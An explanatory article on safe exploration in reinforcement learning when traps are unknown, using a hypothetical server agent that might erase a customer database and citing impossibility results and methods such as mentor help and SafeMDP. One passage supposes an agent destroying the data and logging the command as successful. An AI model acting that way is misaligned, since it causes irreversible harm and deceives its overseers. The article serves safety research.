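# Safe learning when an agent does not know in advance which states are dangerous

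## What does it mean to learn safely when the dangers are unknown?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, observes what follows, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Safe exploration is the study of how to limit the damage an agent does while it learns. The problem is hardest when some mistakes are permanent and the agent does not know in advance which ones.

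Suppose a maintenance agent works on a company's live server, where every command takes effect immediately on real customers' data. The agent has four commands, A, B, C and D, but no manual, and it doesn't know what any of them does. A clears temporary files, B compresses old logs, C restarts the server, and D erases the customer database and every backup.

Researchers usually describe such a situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP with five parts. The states are the server's possible conditions: running normally, disk nearly full, database gone. The actions are the four commands. The transition kernel, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. The reward function, r(s, a), gives the agent a reward at each step, say 1 if customers can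 use the service and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state. Its value is the discounted reward that it can expect from a given starting state:

V(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

With γ = 0.99, a policy that keeps the service up forever has value 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. After a single D, every policy has value 0. "Database gone" is therefore a trap, a state that permanently destroys long-run value once the agent enters it. Irreversible actions don't always lead to traps. An action is irreversible if no available sequence of actions restores the earlier state. Action A is irreversible too, because the temporary files never come back, but losing them does no harm.

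How the agent can find out about D depends on where its data come from. With a simulator, as Chen and colleagues explain, an agent can sample any action from any state, so it can try D without doing any damage. In offline learning, the agent has only a fixed set of old records and can learn about D if somebody once ran it. In online learning, the only data are the results of the agent's own actions, and the agent has to divide its time between exploration (trying things to learn about them) and exploitation (using what already works). The live server is the online case, so the agent learns what D does by running it.

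Standard exploration methods push an agent towards actions whose effects it doesn't know. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes R-max, a widely used method, as treating every poorly known transition as if it carried a bonus equal to the largest reward available. On a server with four commands, an agent using R-max would likely run command D on the first morning if it didn't yet know what D does.

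### Resets and ergodicity

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) write in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that an agent can recover from any error. It usually does so by assuming either that something resets the agent or that the environment is ergodic.

Episodic learning, in which the agent plays many short rounds, relies on resets. The formal definition in *Deep SPI* (2025) includes a reset state that the process reaches with probability 1 under every policy, and from which it restarts at the beginning. Video games meet this condition trivially. *Leave no Trace* (2017) points out that a robot needs a hard-coded reset routine or a person to put it back. The server would need a snapshot that D cannot touch, and restoring it would not undo the emails the server has sent or the orders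 it has taken since.

Moldovan and Abbeel call an MDP ergodic if, for all states s and s′, some policy starting from s reaches s′ with probability 1. (Some researchers call this "communicating".) In an ergodic world, an agent can simply explore whatever it has seldom visited, because it can always get back. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, object that assuming ergodicity means assuming there is no danger.

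A less obvious way to avoid the problem is to score an agent only against the best possible performance from its current state, as some theorists do. Once the database is gone, no action earns any reward, so the agent that erased it performs perfectly by this measure. Plaut and colleagues count this scoring method as another way of assuming that errors are recoverable, which seems right.

Many real systems cannot be reset and are not ergodic. A crashed helicopter cannot fly back to where it started, and a skier can descend into a valley that has no lift. In an earlier workshop paper with the same title, Moldovan and Abbeel reduced the problem to a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5, where an agent can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time. R-max dropped down a cliff and got stuck. Their own explorer, which moved only where it could establish a way back, mapped the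 whole region it started in.

Ergodicity also conflicts logically with safety, as *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) points out. If some states are off limits at every step, an agent that obeys the ban can never visit them, so the assumption that every state can be reached from every other fails. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one repair, which is to add an action that calls a person to return the agent to the reversible states. This works for a robot wedged in a corner, but it cannot restore a database with no surviving copy. Something else has to replace the missing assumptions, because no agent can guarantee a good result without any assumptions.

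### What the agent may not know

"Unknown dangers" can mean several things. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) split a control problem into three parts, any of which may be unknown at the start: a model of how the system behaves, a cost function that defines the task, and a set of safety constraints. The model and the constraints matter most for safety.

Sometimes the agent can recognise danger but does not know what leads to it. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) studies an agent that knows the full reward function, in which negative values mark dangerous actions, but not the transition probabilities. On a server, such an agent would have an alarm for a missing database but not know which command sets it off. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) covers a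 simpler case, in which the transitions are also unknown but each action has one fixed result in each state.

An agent may instead know what its actions do but not which states are safe. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, study a robot that knows the probabilities of where each move will land it. A state x is unsafe if a quantity q(x) exceeds a known threshold, and the robot has to learn q as it goes. Similarly, the server agent with a complete manual would know that D deletes volume 7, but not what volume 7 holds.

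Plaut and colleagues address both kinds of ignorance together, with an agent that starts with no prior knowledge of its environment. This is the hardest case, partly because the agent has more to learn and partly because it has no alarm to signal that it has caused a disaster. If its reward doesn't drop either, it can erase the database and log the command as successful.

Even a perfect alarm does not solve the problem, because the harm from an action can appear later. In a variant of the example, D leaves the database alone but destroys the only stored copy of the key that decrypts it. The server still holds the key in memory, so customers notice nothing. The data become permanently unreadable at the next restart, and every server must restart eventually. After D, the agent therefore has only bad options, even though all its readings are normal. Worse, an agent that blames a failure on its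 most recent action will conclude that C, the restart, is the dangerous command.

Roderick and colleagues call this "delayed danger" and compare it to a tightrope walker who has lost balance but has not yet hit the ground. To address it, they define a safe set of states and actions, none of them immediately dangerous. The set is closed, meaning that whatever happens after an action in the set, another action in the set is still available, so an agent inside it can stay there forever. Shinde and colleagues similarly check whether a state is safe in itself and then whether the robot could get back from it.

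*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) quantifies delayed danger by calling an action p-irrecoverable if even the best possible behaviour afterwards leads to an unsafe state with probability at least p. Destroying the key is irrecoverable with p = 1. The paper also has to assume that, whatever the agent does after an irrecoverable action, an unsafe state follows within some fixed number of steps with at least a set probability. This is reasonable for a robot that is already tipping over, but doubtful for a server that restarts twice a year, where a mistake may not cause a failure until the next restart.

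### Two meanings of "model-free"

Papers on this subject often describe their methods as model-free, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the term for a setting in which the transition function is unknown, so the agent starts without a model. Chen and colleagues use it for an algorithm that learns values or policies directly from data and never estimates a model.

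Theorists have a stricter test for this last sense. According to *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an algorithm qualifies only if its memory use grows more slowly than the space needed to store the MDP. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, a full table of transition probabilities has 10 million entries (1,000 × 10 × 1,000), while a table with one value for each state and action has 10,000.

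The agent in Roderick and colleagues' work starts with no transition model and then builds one, so it is model-free in the looser sense and model-based in the stricter one. The distinction matters for safety because a learned model lets an agent compute where a series of familiar actions leads before it takes the first one. Neither approach helps with an action the agent has never tried, unless something connects that action to others it has tried.

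### How strong is the guarantee?

"Safe" also needs a definition. The table ranks the usual safety guarantees from strongest to weakest and shows what each would allow if many companies ran the maintenance agent for 10,000 commands.

| Guarantee | Condition | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Never fails | Probability of any failure is 0 | No losses |
| Lifetime risk | Probability of any failure, ever, is at most δ | With δ = 1%, one server in 100 loses its data |
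| Per-step risk | Probability of failure at each step is at most ε | With ε = 1 in 10,000, about 63 servers in 100 lose their data |
| Average cost | Expected total cost stays below a budget | With a budget of one failure per server, every server can lose its data |
| Safe after training | Any of the above, for the finished policy only | Any number of losses during training |

Agents can rarely meet the standard in the top row. Moldovan and Abbeel consider it too restrictive for most environments, because there is usually a tiny chance that an unlucky sequence of events will break the system. Brunke and colleagues list hard constraints as their highest safety level, but add that a guarantee can only come from the assumptions built into the problem.

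The difference between lifetime risk and per-step risk is the one most likely to mislead. If each command carries a risk ε of disaster, given that nothing has gone wrong so far, the chance of getting through n commands safely is (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 1/10,000 and n = 10,000, that is about 0.37, which leaves a 63% chance of disaster. At one command a minute, the agent reaches 10,000 commands in about a week.

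The steps need not be independent for this to hold. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, a study of AI agents that carry out long tasks with software tools, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that if the risk is at least ε at every safety-critical step, whatever has happened before, then the chance of failure within n such steps is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. A guarantee that the risk is at most ε per step allows eventual failure but does not make it certain, because it sets no minimum risk, which Shen and colleagues' result requires. Strictly speaking, Roderick and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they say that an agent with only a per-step guarantee will, given enough time, take a dangerous action with probability 1.

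Adding the per-step risks gives an upper bound on the lifetime risk, since by Boole's inequality the chance that any of several events happens is no more than the sum of their chances. To limit the lifetime risk over 10,000 commands to 1%, it is enough to hold the risk of each command to one in a million, a hundred times stricter than before.

A limit on average cost is harder to classify. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) use Boole's inequality to show that a cap on the expected number of unsafe steps also caps the probability of ever being unsafe. An undiscounted budget of 0.01 expected failures is therefore at least as strict as a 1% limit on lifetime risk. But budgets are often looser than that, and many formulations discount future costs just as they discount rewards, which is plainly wrong for permanent harm. With a discount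 factor of 0.99, the certain loss of the database at step 1,000 adds only about 0.00004 to the total, which hardly any budget would rule out.

The definition of a lifetime also matters. Mestres and colleagues can require that a robot stay within safe states for a whole run with probability at least 1 − δ, but a run is one episode, and training takes many. At a 1% risk per run, the chance of leaving the safe states at least once in 100 runs is about 63%. That was tolerable because they trained the policies in simulation before moving them to a humanoid robot and a small drone. For an agent that learns on the live server, the lifetime has to include every command since the agent was switched on.

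Many well-known methods do not guarantee safety during training. Wachi and colleagues list 18 online algorithms based on expected cumulative cost, and only one, DOPE, has a guarantee that covers the training period. Of the other 17, several guarantee safety once learning has converged, but the survey lists no safety guarantee for most. Safety after convergence may be enough for an agent in a simulator, but it is not enough on the server, where the agent could run D before learning to avoid it.

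Shen and colleagues show that an agent that runs indefinitely is certain to fail eventually if the lower bounds on its risk at each step add up to infinity. If the risk at step k is 1/(100k), it falls steadily, but the total chance of failure still reaches about 9% after 10,000 steps and keeps climbing towards 100%. If the risk falls faster, as 1/(100k²), the risks over all steps add up to less than 1.7%, so the chance of ever failing is also below 1.7%. To guarantee safety with no end date, an agent therefore cannot keep taking even a very small fixed risk at each step, and its exploration must either become safer quickly or stop.

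## Can safety be guaranteed with no prior knowledge?

No algorithm can guarantee safety with no prior knowledge. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows this with an example that has two environments and one decision. In the first environment, the agent starts in a state where action a earns a reward of 1 and changes nothing, while action b moves it to another state where it earns 0 forever. The second environment is identical except that a and b are swapped.

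Suppose the maintenance agent is working on one of two servers but doesn't know which. Each server has two unlabelled commands, X and Y. On the X-safe server, X does routine maintenance and Y erases the database with all its backups. On the Y-safe server, the effects of X and Y are swapped.

### One choice on two servers

The proof has three steps.

1. Before its first command, the agent has observed nothing that differs between the servers. It therefore chooses X with the same probability p on both.
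2. On the X-safe server it destroys the data if it chooses Y, which has probability 1 − p. On the Y-safe server it destroys the data if it chooses X, which has probability p.
3. These two probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

An agent that always starts with X never fails on the X-safe server and always fails on the Y-safe one. An agent that chooses by coin toss fails half the time on either server, and no agent can do better in the worst case. More computing power or a cleverer learning rule doesn't help, because the agent has nothing to learn from until it runs a command. The first command shows which server it has, but if that command was unsafe, the agent has already failed.

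Theorists usually express this as regret, the difference between the best policy's total reward and the agent's. Over T steps, the best policy earns T, while an agent that falls into the trap at once earns almost nothing. The agent's expected regret is therefore about T/2 or more on at least one of the servers. Kosoy counts an environment as learned when regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than T and the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. A regret of T/2 grows in proportion to T, so it does not meet this definition.

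Suppose the agent has a third command, "wait", which does no harm, earns no reward and reveals nothing. Let q be the probability that the agent ever runs X or Y. Waiting looks the same on both servers, so q is the same on both, and by the same addition as before, the agent falls into the trap with probability at least q/2 on one of them. To keep that risk below 1% on both servers, the agent must keep q below 2%, which means waiting forever with a probability of more than 98%. This protects the data, but the agent almost certainly never maintains the server or learns anything about it.

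Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, prove a similar result for an agent that already has a policy for familiar conditions. In each round, the agent sees an input and either commits (runs the policy) or abstains. Abstaining earns 0 and gives no information about what committing would have earned. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Two assumptions help the agent: committing earns a positive reward at one reference point, the most familiar input, and the reward is Lipschitz, changing by at most L per unit of distance between inputs.

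Knowing one safe point does not help an agent whose inputs all lie far from it. Suppose the agent faces T inputs, all at distance T from the reference point. Under the assumptions, committing could always earn 1 or always earn 1 − LT, which is a loss of 999 when L = 1 and T = 1,000. If the two reward functions are equally likely, an agent that ever commits has an expected regret of at least 499.5, because it makes its first commitment without knowing which function applies. An agent that never commits has an expected regret of at least 500. Both figures grow in proportion to T, so no mixture of the two strategies gives sublinear regret.

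Liaw and Plaut also show that an agent has to take into account how far an input is from the reference point. If the average distance is infinite, an algorithm that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. This could affect the many standard algorithms that begin by trying every action once.

### Ten choices, and Heaven or Hell

A real job takes more than one decision. Suppose it takes ten, each between two unlabelled commands, one of which destroys the data, and suppose that knowing which command is safe at one decision gives no clue about the others. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible servers, and any fixed sequence of ten commands leaves the data intact on exactly one of them. Averaged over all the servers, every agent that completes the job therefore has a 1 in 1,024 chance of leaving the data intact, even if it chooses at random.

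The figure is so low because the decisions are independent. If the safe command were the same at all ten decisions, one success would reveal the safe command for the other nine, and the chance of survival would be 1/2.

Plaut and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. In Kosoy's pair, the safe action keeps things as they are, but here the agent could also miss out on the high reward. It can't ignore an untried action that might lead to high reward forever, but it can't risk trying it either, because the action might lead to low reward forever. Even an agent with a tolerable routine faces this problem. If the routine earns 1/2 per step and an untried action would have earned 1 per step forever, an agent that sticks to the routine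 loses T/2 in reward over T steps.

The example appeared earlier in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000), which describes two environments where the first output leads either to heaven, with a reward of 1 forever, or to hell, with a reward of 0 forever. Hutter concluded that no single system can do well in both environments and proposed an easier standard.

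### An easier standard that is still dangerous

Under Hutter's easier standard, a wrong first choice counts as one wrong decision rather than the loss of all T rewards. Every later decision is compared with the best one available from wherever the agent has ended up. Hutter thought this was fairer to an agent that had too little information to choose correctly.

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines this idea precisely in two ways. Both definitions apply to a class of environments, which usually contains every computable environment, meaning every one that a computer program could simulate. Let h be the history so far, V*(h) the highest value that any policy could achieve after h, and Vᵖ(h) the value of the agent's own policy after h, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the gap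 V*(h) − Vᵖ(h) shrinks to 0 over time. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gap over time shrinks to 0. The weak version allows infinitely many serious mistakes if they become rare enough.

Both values are calculated from the history that the agent has produced. If the agent has erased the database, V*(h) and Vᵖ(h) are both 0, so it again scores perfectly. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this problem and say it seems unavoidable when errors can be permanent. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) add that an agent can achieve weak asymptotic optimality by steering into traps, where the best policy is often simple.

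A standard this lenient might seem to leave room for caution. Cohen and colleagues prove that it doesn't. Their theorem, "Curiosity Killed (or Incapacitated) the Strong Cat", covers any strongly asymptotically optimal agent in an environment that satisfies what they call the No Heaven assumption. With probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. The terms have exact meanings:

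- An event is a set of complete histories, such as all those in which the agent erases the customer database.
- The No Heaven assumption is that no course of action in the true environment has a value that approaches 1. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but it cannot settle into receiving almost nothing else.
- An event stays accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan, carried out for a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε > 0. If no such situation keeps recurring, the event has become inaccessible.

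The proof shows that the agent can never permanently stop trying any action. Suppose a server runs a backup every night, and using a certain repair command during a backup has a 1% chance of destroying all the data. The agent has used the command during a backup three times, with poor results, and its policy is never to do so again.

A second environment could behave exactly like the first until the fourth such repair, then give the maximum reward forever. A program could simulate this environment, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to do well there too. If the agent never attempts a fourth repair, it sees the same things in both environments and behaves the same way. In the second environment, it could reach heaven with one command every night, so V*(h) is 1 at those moments. But the agent's own value stays clearly below 1, by the No Heaven assumption. The gap never closes, which contradicts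 asymptotic optimality. The agent must therefore attempt a fourth repair, and the same argument requires a fifth, a sixth and so on without end.

If every attempt carries at least a 1% risk of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most about 0.004%, and that chance approaches zero as the attempts continue. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he never ruled out that he was missing something wonderful, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump repeatedly.

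The agent avoids disaster only if the opportunity for it disappears. When the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an agent in the real world that cannot reach any state of destruction has probably lost most of its other abilities too. For other events, losing the opportunity can be what people want. If the administrators permanently remove the repair command, the agent can no longer use it to destroy the data, and the theorem holds with the database intact. The theorem implies that people cannot trust an agent of this kind to leave the dangerous command alone if it stays available indefinitely.

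The result is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. The event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, meaning opportunities for it no longer make up a lasting share of all time steps. An opportunity that arises only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on recurs forever but isn't regular, so a weakly optimal agent may be able to pass it up.

### How far do these arguments reach?

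The theorem matters little unless some agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can be, at least for commonly used discount functions. But *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) constructs an agent called Inq, which explores at random times, and proves that it is strongly asymptotically optimal if there is a fixed limit on how far ahead it has to look.

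Lattimore and Hutter also proved that no computable deterministic policy meets even the weak standard in every computable environment. An environment can run a copy of the agent's program to compute its next action, then give a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. A deterministic program on a real server therefore falls outside the theorem that agents meeting this standard try everything, so the theorem does not predict that every deployed agent will do so. It is better read as a reason not to demand optimality in every conceivable environment.

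Both arguments concern the worst case over a class of environments that prior knowledge has not narrowed. Kosoy's argument holds only if both arrangements of X and Y remain possible. Cohen and colleagues' argument depends on the agent, unlike any human administrator, taking seriously an environment in which the fourth failed repair opens the gates of heaven.

An agent that weighs environments by their probability can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always earns 1/2, and the other earns 0 until some unknown date and 1 afterwards. The agent starts with a 50% probability that this date never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, one early trial of the uncertain action is worthwhile because it raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and earns nothing, the odds that the date will never come rise to 102 to 1. Another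 trial is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent stays with the reliable action for good. If the other action starts earning 1 at step 200, the agent never finds out. Cohen and colleagues regard this behaviour as reasonable, given what continued exploration leads to.

Prior odds also change the average risk in the two-server problem. Suppose the agent knows, correctly, that X is the safe command on 99 servers out of 100. Choosing X then lowers the average risk from 50% to 1%. The worst case is unchanged, because an agent that follows the odds still destroys the data on every server where Y is the safe command. Even with a good prior, the remaining 1% risk builds up over a series of independent decisions.

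The prior also has to be right, and experience may never correct a wrong one. Leike and Hutter show this with what they call a dogmatic prior, which can be built around any policy that earns a reasonable reward, such as clearing temporary files and never doing anything else. The prior gives 99% probability to an environment that looks normal while the agent follows the policy but gives a reward of 0 forever after any departure from it. The agent therefore expects at most 0.01 from departing, and it keeps to the policy as long as it expects to earn more than that by doing so. While it follows the policy, its observations are the same whether or not departures would be punished, so the 99% never changes. This makes the agent very safe if the policy is harmless, but it also keeps the agent from abandoning a bad policy. Leike and Hutter consider such priors unnatural, but they know of no agreed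 way to pick out the natural ones.

Other kinds of information can help more. Suppose that nine times out of ten, the first use of a fatal command only stalls the server, and that the agent recognises the stall as a warning and switches to the other command. A blind first choice is then fatal with probability 1/2 × 1/10 = 5%. This only works if the agent already knows what a stall means, and it would fail if the danger gave no early sign. Plaut and colleagues note that their own model leaves out this kind of learning, such as when a person who survives serious food poisoning becomes more careful about food.

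A demonstration helps most. If the agent watches a trusted administrator run X, and the administrator never enters a trap, the agent can rule out the Y-safe server and the risk is zero. But the demonstration shows only that X is safe, so in a larger class of environments, where Y might be fatal, harmless or better than X, the agent would still know nothing about Y.

| What the agent has to go on | Average survival, one decision | Average survival, ten independent decisions |
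|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0.1% |
| Correct odds of 99 to 1 at each decision | 99% | 90% |
| A warning nine times out of ten | 95% | 60% |
| A trustworthy demonstration of each decision | 100% | 100% |

### Which assumptions make guarantees possible?

Plaut and colleagues sort the ways around the Heaven or Hell problem into three groups, based on whether they assume that all errors are recoverable, that the agent has prior knowledge, or that it can get outside help.

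Assuming recoverability rules out traps. The assumption can take the form of resets, ergodicity or a limit on rewards. Liaw and Plaut point out that in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among actions that don't change its situation, it is enough that no single choice can have an unlimited expected loss. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), Leike, Lattimore and colleagues study an agent that repeatedly picks an environment at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. Even without recoverability, the agent's expected gap from the optimum, measured from wherever it has ended up, shrinks to zero. To prove sublinear regret, which also counts what the agent lost before reaching that point, they have to assume recoverability, and they call this assumption unavoidable.

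Lacking prior knowledge can increase an agent's regret even when its errors are recoverable. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) compares two nearly identical environments, each with two states and two actions. The agent doesn't know the bias span, which measures how much the starting state can affect total reward in the long run. If the agent keeps its regret over T steps below T/2 in one environment, its regret in the other must grow in proportion to a number B. Because B doesn't grow with T, the agent can make up for this regret over a long enough run, but it can't recover from a trap. Algorithms that rely on errors being recoverable are therefore a poor choice where traps exist. Kosoy observes that, in sufficiently general environments, those with sublinear regret over repeated episodes eventually enter every trap they encounter.

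Prior knowledge rules out one of the two servers before the first command. In the strongest form, the agent knows the exact safety constraint, as if somebody had labelled the commands. A weaker form is a fallback policy that the agent knows to be safe. According to Liaw and Plaut, many methods of this type also require knowledge of how far the fallback stays below the permitted cost, and a limit on how far any one step can exceed that cost. If the fallback stays 0.02 below the permitted cost and an exploratory step exceeds it by at most 1, the agent can explore just under 2% of the time and still meet the limit on average. Meeting the limit on average is sensible for something like fuel consumption, but on the live server it could mean running the fatal command within the first hundred steps.

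Liaw and Plaut's own algorithm relies on different knowledge: the Lipschitz condition and the familiar reference point. It commits only within a trusted region around that point, and only where the evidence hasn't shown that committing does harm. When the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, it achieves sublinear regret. The guarantee weakens exponentially as the number of dimensions needed to describe an input grows.

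Outside help supplies knowledge the agent lacks. Kosoy argues that the knowledge needed for any task a person can do already exists, but that much of it is intuitive and hard to specify formally. It may therefore be easier to let a person take part while the agent learns. Kosoy's algorithm passes doubtful actions to an adviser, and Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, leaves all exploration to a mentor. Liaw and Plaut doubt that every AI system can have a human supervisor as the number of systems grows. Even when help will eventually come, an agent may have to act safely on its own until it arrives.

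In practice the three groups overlap. Plaut and colleagues describe their agent as having no prior knowledge and rely on a mentor to keep it safe. But the agent also has to measure how similar two states are and know a class of policies that includes the mentor's. They also assume that an action the mentor recommends in one state is about as safe in similar states. They note that without this last assumption, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even with a mentor.

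## What does a known safe starting point buy?

An agent that starts in states it knows to be safe can begin learning without guessing where it is safe to go. To expand beyond those states, it must use what it measures there to infer whether nearby states are also safe. This usually requires assuming a limit on how quickly safety can change from one state to the next, which lets the agent enlarge its safe set gradually.

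Suppose the maintenance agent also controls the cooling of the server room. A warmer room saves electricity, but the processors fail if they overheat. The agent can measure their headroom, a number that falls as they approach their temperature limit, and must keep it at 1 unit or more. The operators have run the room at 20°C for years without trouble. They also believe, from the equipment's design, that headroom drops by at most 2 units per degree. This is a Lipschitz condition with constant L = 2.

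The sensor is noisy, so the agent works with a lower confidence bound, a value that the true headroom very probably exceeds. At 20°C the bound is 7. If the agent raises the temperature by d degrees, headroom can fall to 7 − 2d at worst, which is at least 1 if d is 3 or less. The agent can therefore go to 23°C, a setting nobody has tried. It then measures the headroom there and repeats the calculation.

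| Setting measured | Lower bound on headroom | Largest safe move | New upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 7 | (7 − 1)/2 = 3 degrees | 23°C |
| 23°C | 5 | (5 − 1)/2 = 2 degrees | 25°C |
| 25°C | 4 | (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 degrees | 26.5°C |
| 26.5°C | 2 | (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 degrees | 27°C |
| 27°C | 1.2 | (1.2 − 1)/2 = 0.1 degrees | 27.1°C |

The agent's moves shrink as it nears the danger, and it ends up about 7 degrees warmer than it began. A thermostat that accepts only whole degrees would stop it sooner. If the lower bound at 26°C is 2.7, the largest safe move from there is 0.85 degrees, so the agent can never certify 27°C even though that setting is safe.

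All of this depends on L being right. If headroom can really drop by 5 units per degree, it could be 7 − 15 = −8 at 23°C, and the agent's first move could destroy the processors. With the correct L, the agent would have moved at most 1.2 degrees. More readings at 20°C would not have exposed the mistake, because the drop might be gentle up to 21°C and steep beyond it, where the fans reach full speed. Assuming a very large L as a precaution can prevent the agent from exploring. On the whole-degree thermostat, an L above 6 keeps the agent at 20°C unless further readings raise the lower bound.

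### Checking the way back

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, turned this calculation into an algorithm called SafeMDP. Their agent knows where every action leads, and each action has one fixed result. What it doesn't know is a safety quantity r(s), which must stay at or above a threshold h in every state s that it visits. A new state s passes the safety test if some state s′ in the current safe set satisfies

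l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h,

where l(s′) is the lower confidence bound on r(s′) and d(s, s′) is the distance between the two states.

A new state must pass this test, and the agent must also be able to reach it in one step from the current safe set and return to that set, in any number of steps, through states that pass the test. If the chiller shuts down at 24°C and restarts only once the room has cooled to 22°C, the agent would have no way to cool the room again from 24°C, even if the headroom there is ample. SafeMDP takes the effects of actions as known, so it would exclude 24°C, but only if somebody had told the agent about the shutdown.

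The confidence bounds come from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over the functions that r might be. Each measurement narrows the plausible range of r at the measured state and, to a lesser degree, at similar states. The designer chooses a kernel, a function that determines how far this effect spreads. The range at each state is μ ± √β·σ, where μ is the current estimate, σ is its standard deviation and β sets how cautious the range is. SafeMDP keeps only the overlap of the ranges it has calculated so far for each state, so a certified state stays certified.

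To save measurements, the agent considers only "expanders", which are safe states where a reading at the top of the plausible range would certify at least one new state as safe. It takes the shortest safe path to the expander with the widest range, measures there and recalculates. It stops when no expander has a range wider than a chosen accuracy ε.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state. They also prove that after a finite number of measurements it has certified as safe every state that anyone could safely reach while knowing r only to within ε. The safety guarantee requires a correct L, a known bound on how irregular r is relative to the kernel, bounded measurement noise, and a safe starting set whose states the agent can travel between. The last condition is easy to meet, since one safe state where the agent can stay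 put is enough.

They tested the method in simulation on a 120 by 70 metre map of Mars. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, and they set the safety limit at 25°. The map included a crater that the rover could enter but not leave, since it was allowed to drive down steep slopes but not up them. In 525 iterations SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe climb. A version without the return check soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target. A version that ignored the slope limit crossed the crater's rim and eventually attempted an unsafe climb.

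However, the rover did not run the version covered by the theorem. The theorem requires β = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ), where B is the bound on irregularity, t is the measurement number and γ measures how much t readings can reveal about r. With δ = 5%, β is more than 8,000 times γ at the first measurement. In the experiment, β was fixed at 2, and L was used only to pick expanders. Turchetta and colleagues explain that this choice aims for safety at each iteration rather than over the whole run, because the stricter version explores very cautiously. The Mars result is therefore evidence that a looser method can work on one piece of terrain, but it does not test the lifetime guarantee.

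### Lower computing costs and fewer assumptions

Gaussian processes become slow as data accumulate because the computation needed to update them grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of all measurements taken within a fixed radius λ of a state. Its algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, stores running totals for each state. A new measurement changes only the totals of nearby states, so the time per update doesn't grow with the number of earlier measurements.

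The algorithm keeps SafeMDP's tests for safety, reach and return, and also stays safe for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. It still needs known transitions and a known L, but it does not need the bound on irregularity. Murali and colleagues argue that L can be more intuitive to estimate from data than that bound. They may be right, but data from inside the safe set cannot rule out a steeper drop outside it, as with the fans in the server room.

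Averaging over neighbours adds an error of up to Lλ that more data cannot remove. If the cooling agent pooled readings from within half a degree, its lower bound would always be at least 1 unit below its estimate. In one of Murali and colleagues' tests, on a grid of 400 squares with L = 0.08 and λ = 1, their formula gives a margin of about 0.33 after one nearby reading and 0.10 after a hundred. The margin can never fall below 0.08.

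They also ran CoLSafe-MDP on a 40 × 40 map of Martian terrain, about a sixth of it unsafe, and compared it with an earlier Gaussian-process method called SNO-MDP. CoLSafe-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds with no safety violations, while SNO-MDP took 10.73 seconds and had one violation. Murali and colleagues also report 1,979 certified safe states for CoLSafe-MDP and 674 for SNO-MDP, but the map has only 1,600 squares, so it is unclear what was counted to get the larger figure.

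CoLSafe-MDP needs less computation but more exploration, since it expands its safe set more cautiously and takes more iterations. It suits a rover with a weak processor but is a poor choice for the server room, where each new setting might take an hour to settle and the calculation takes seconds either way.

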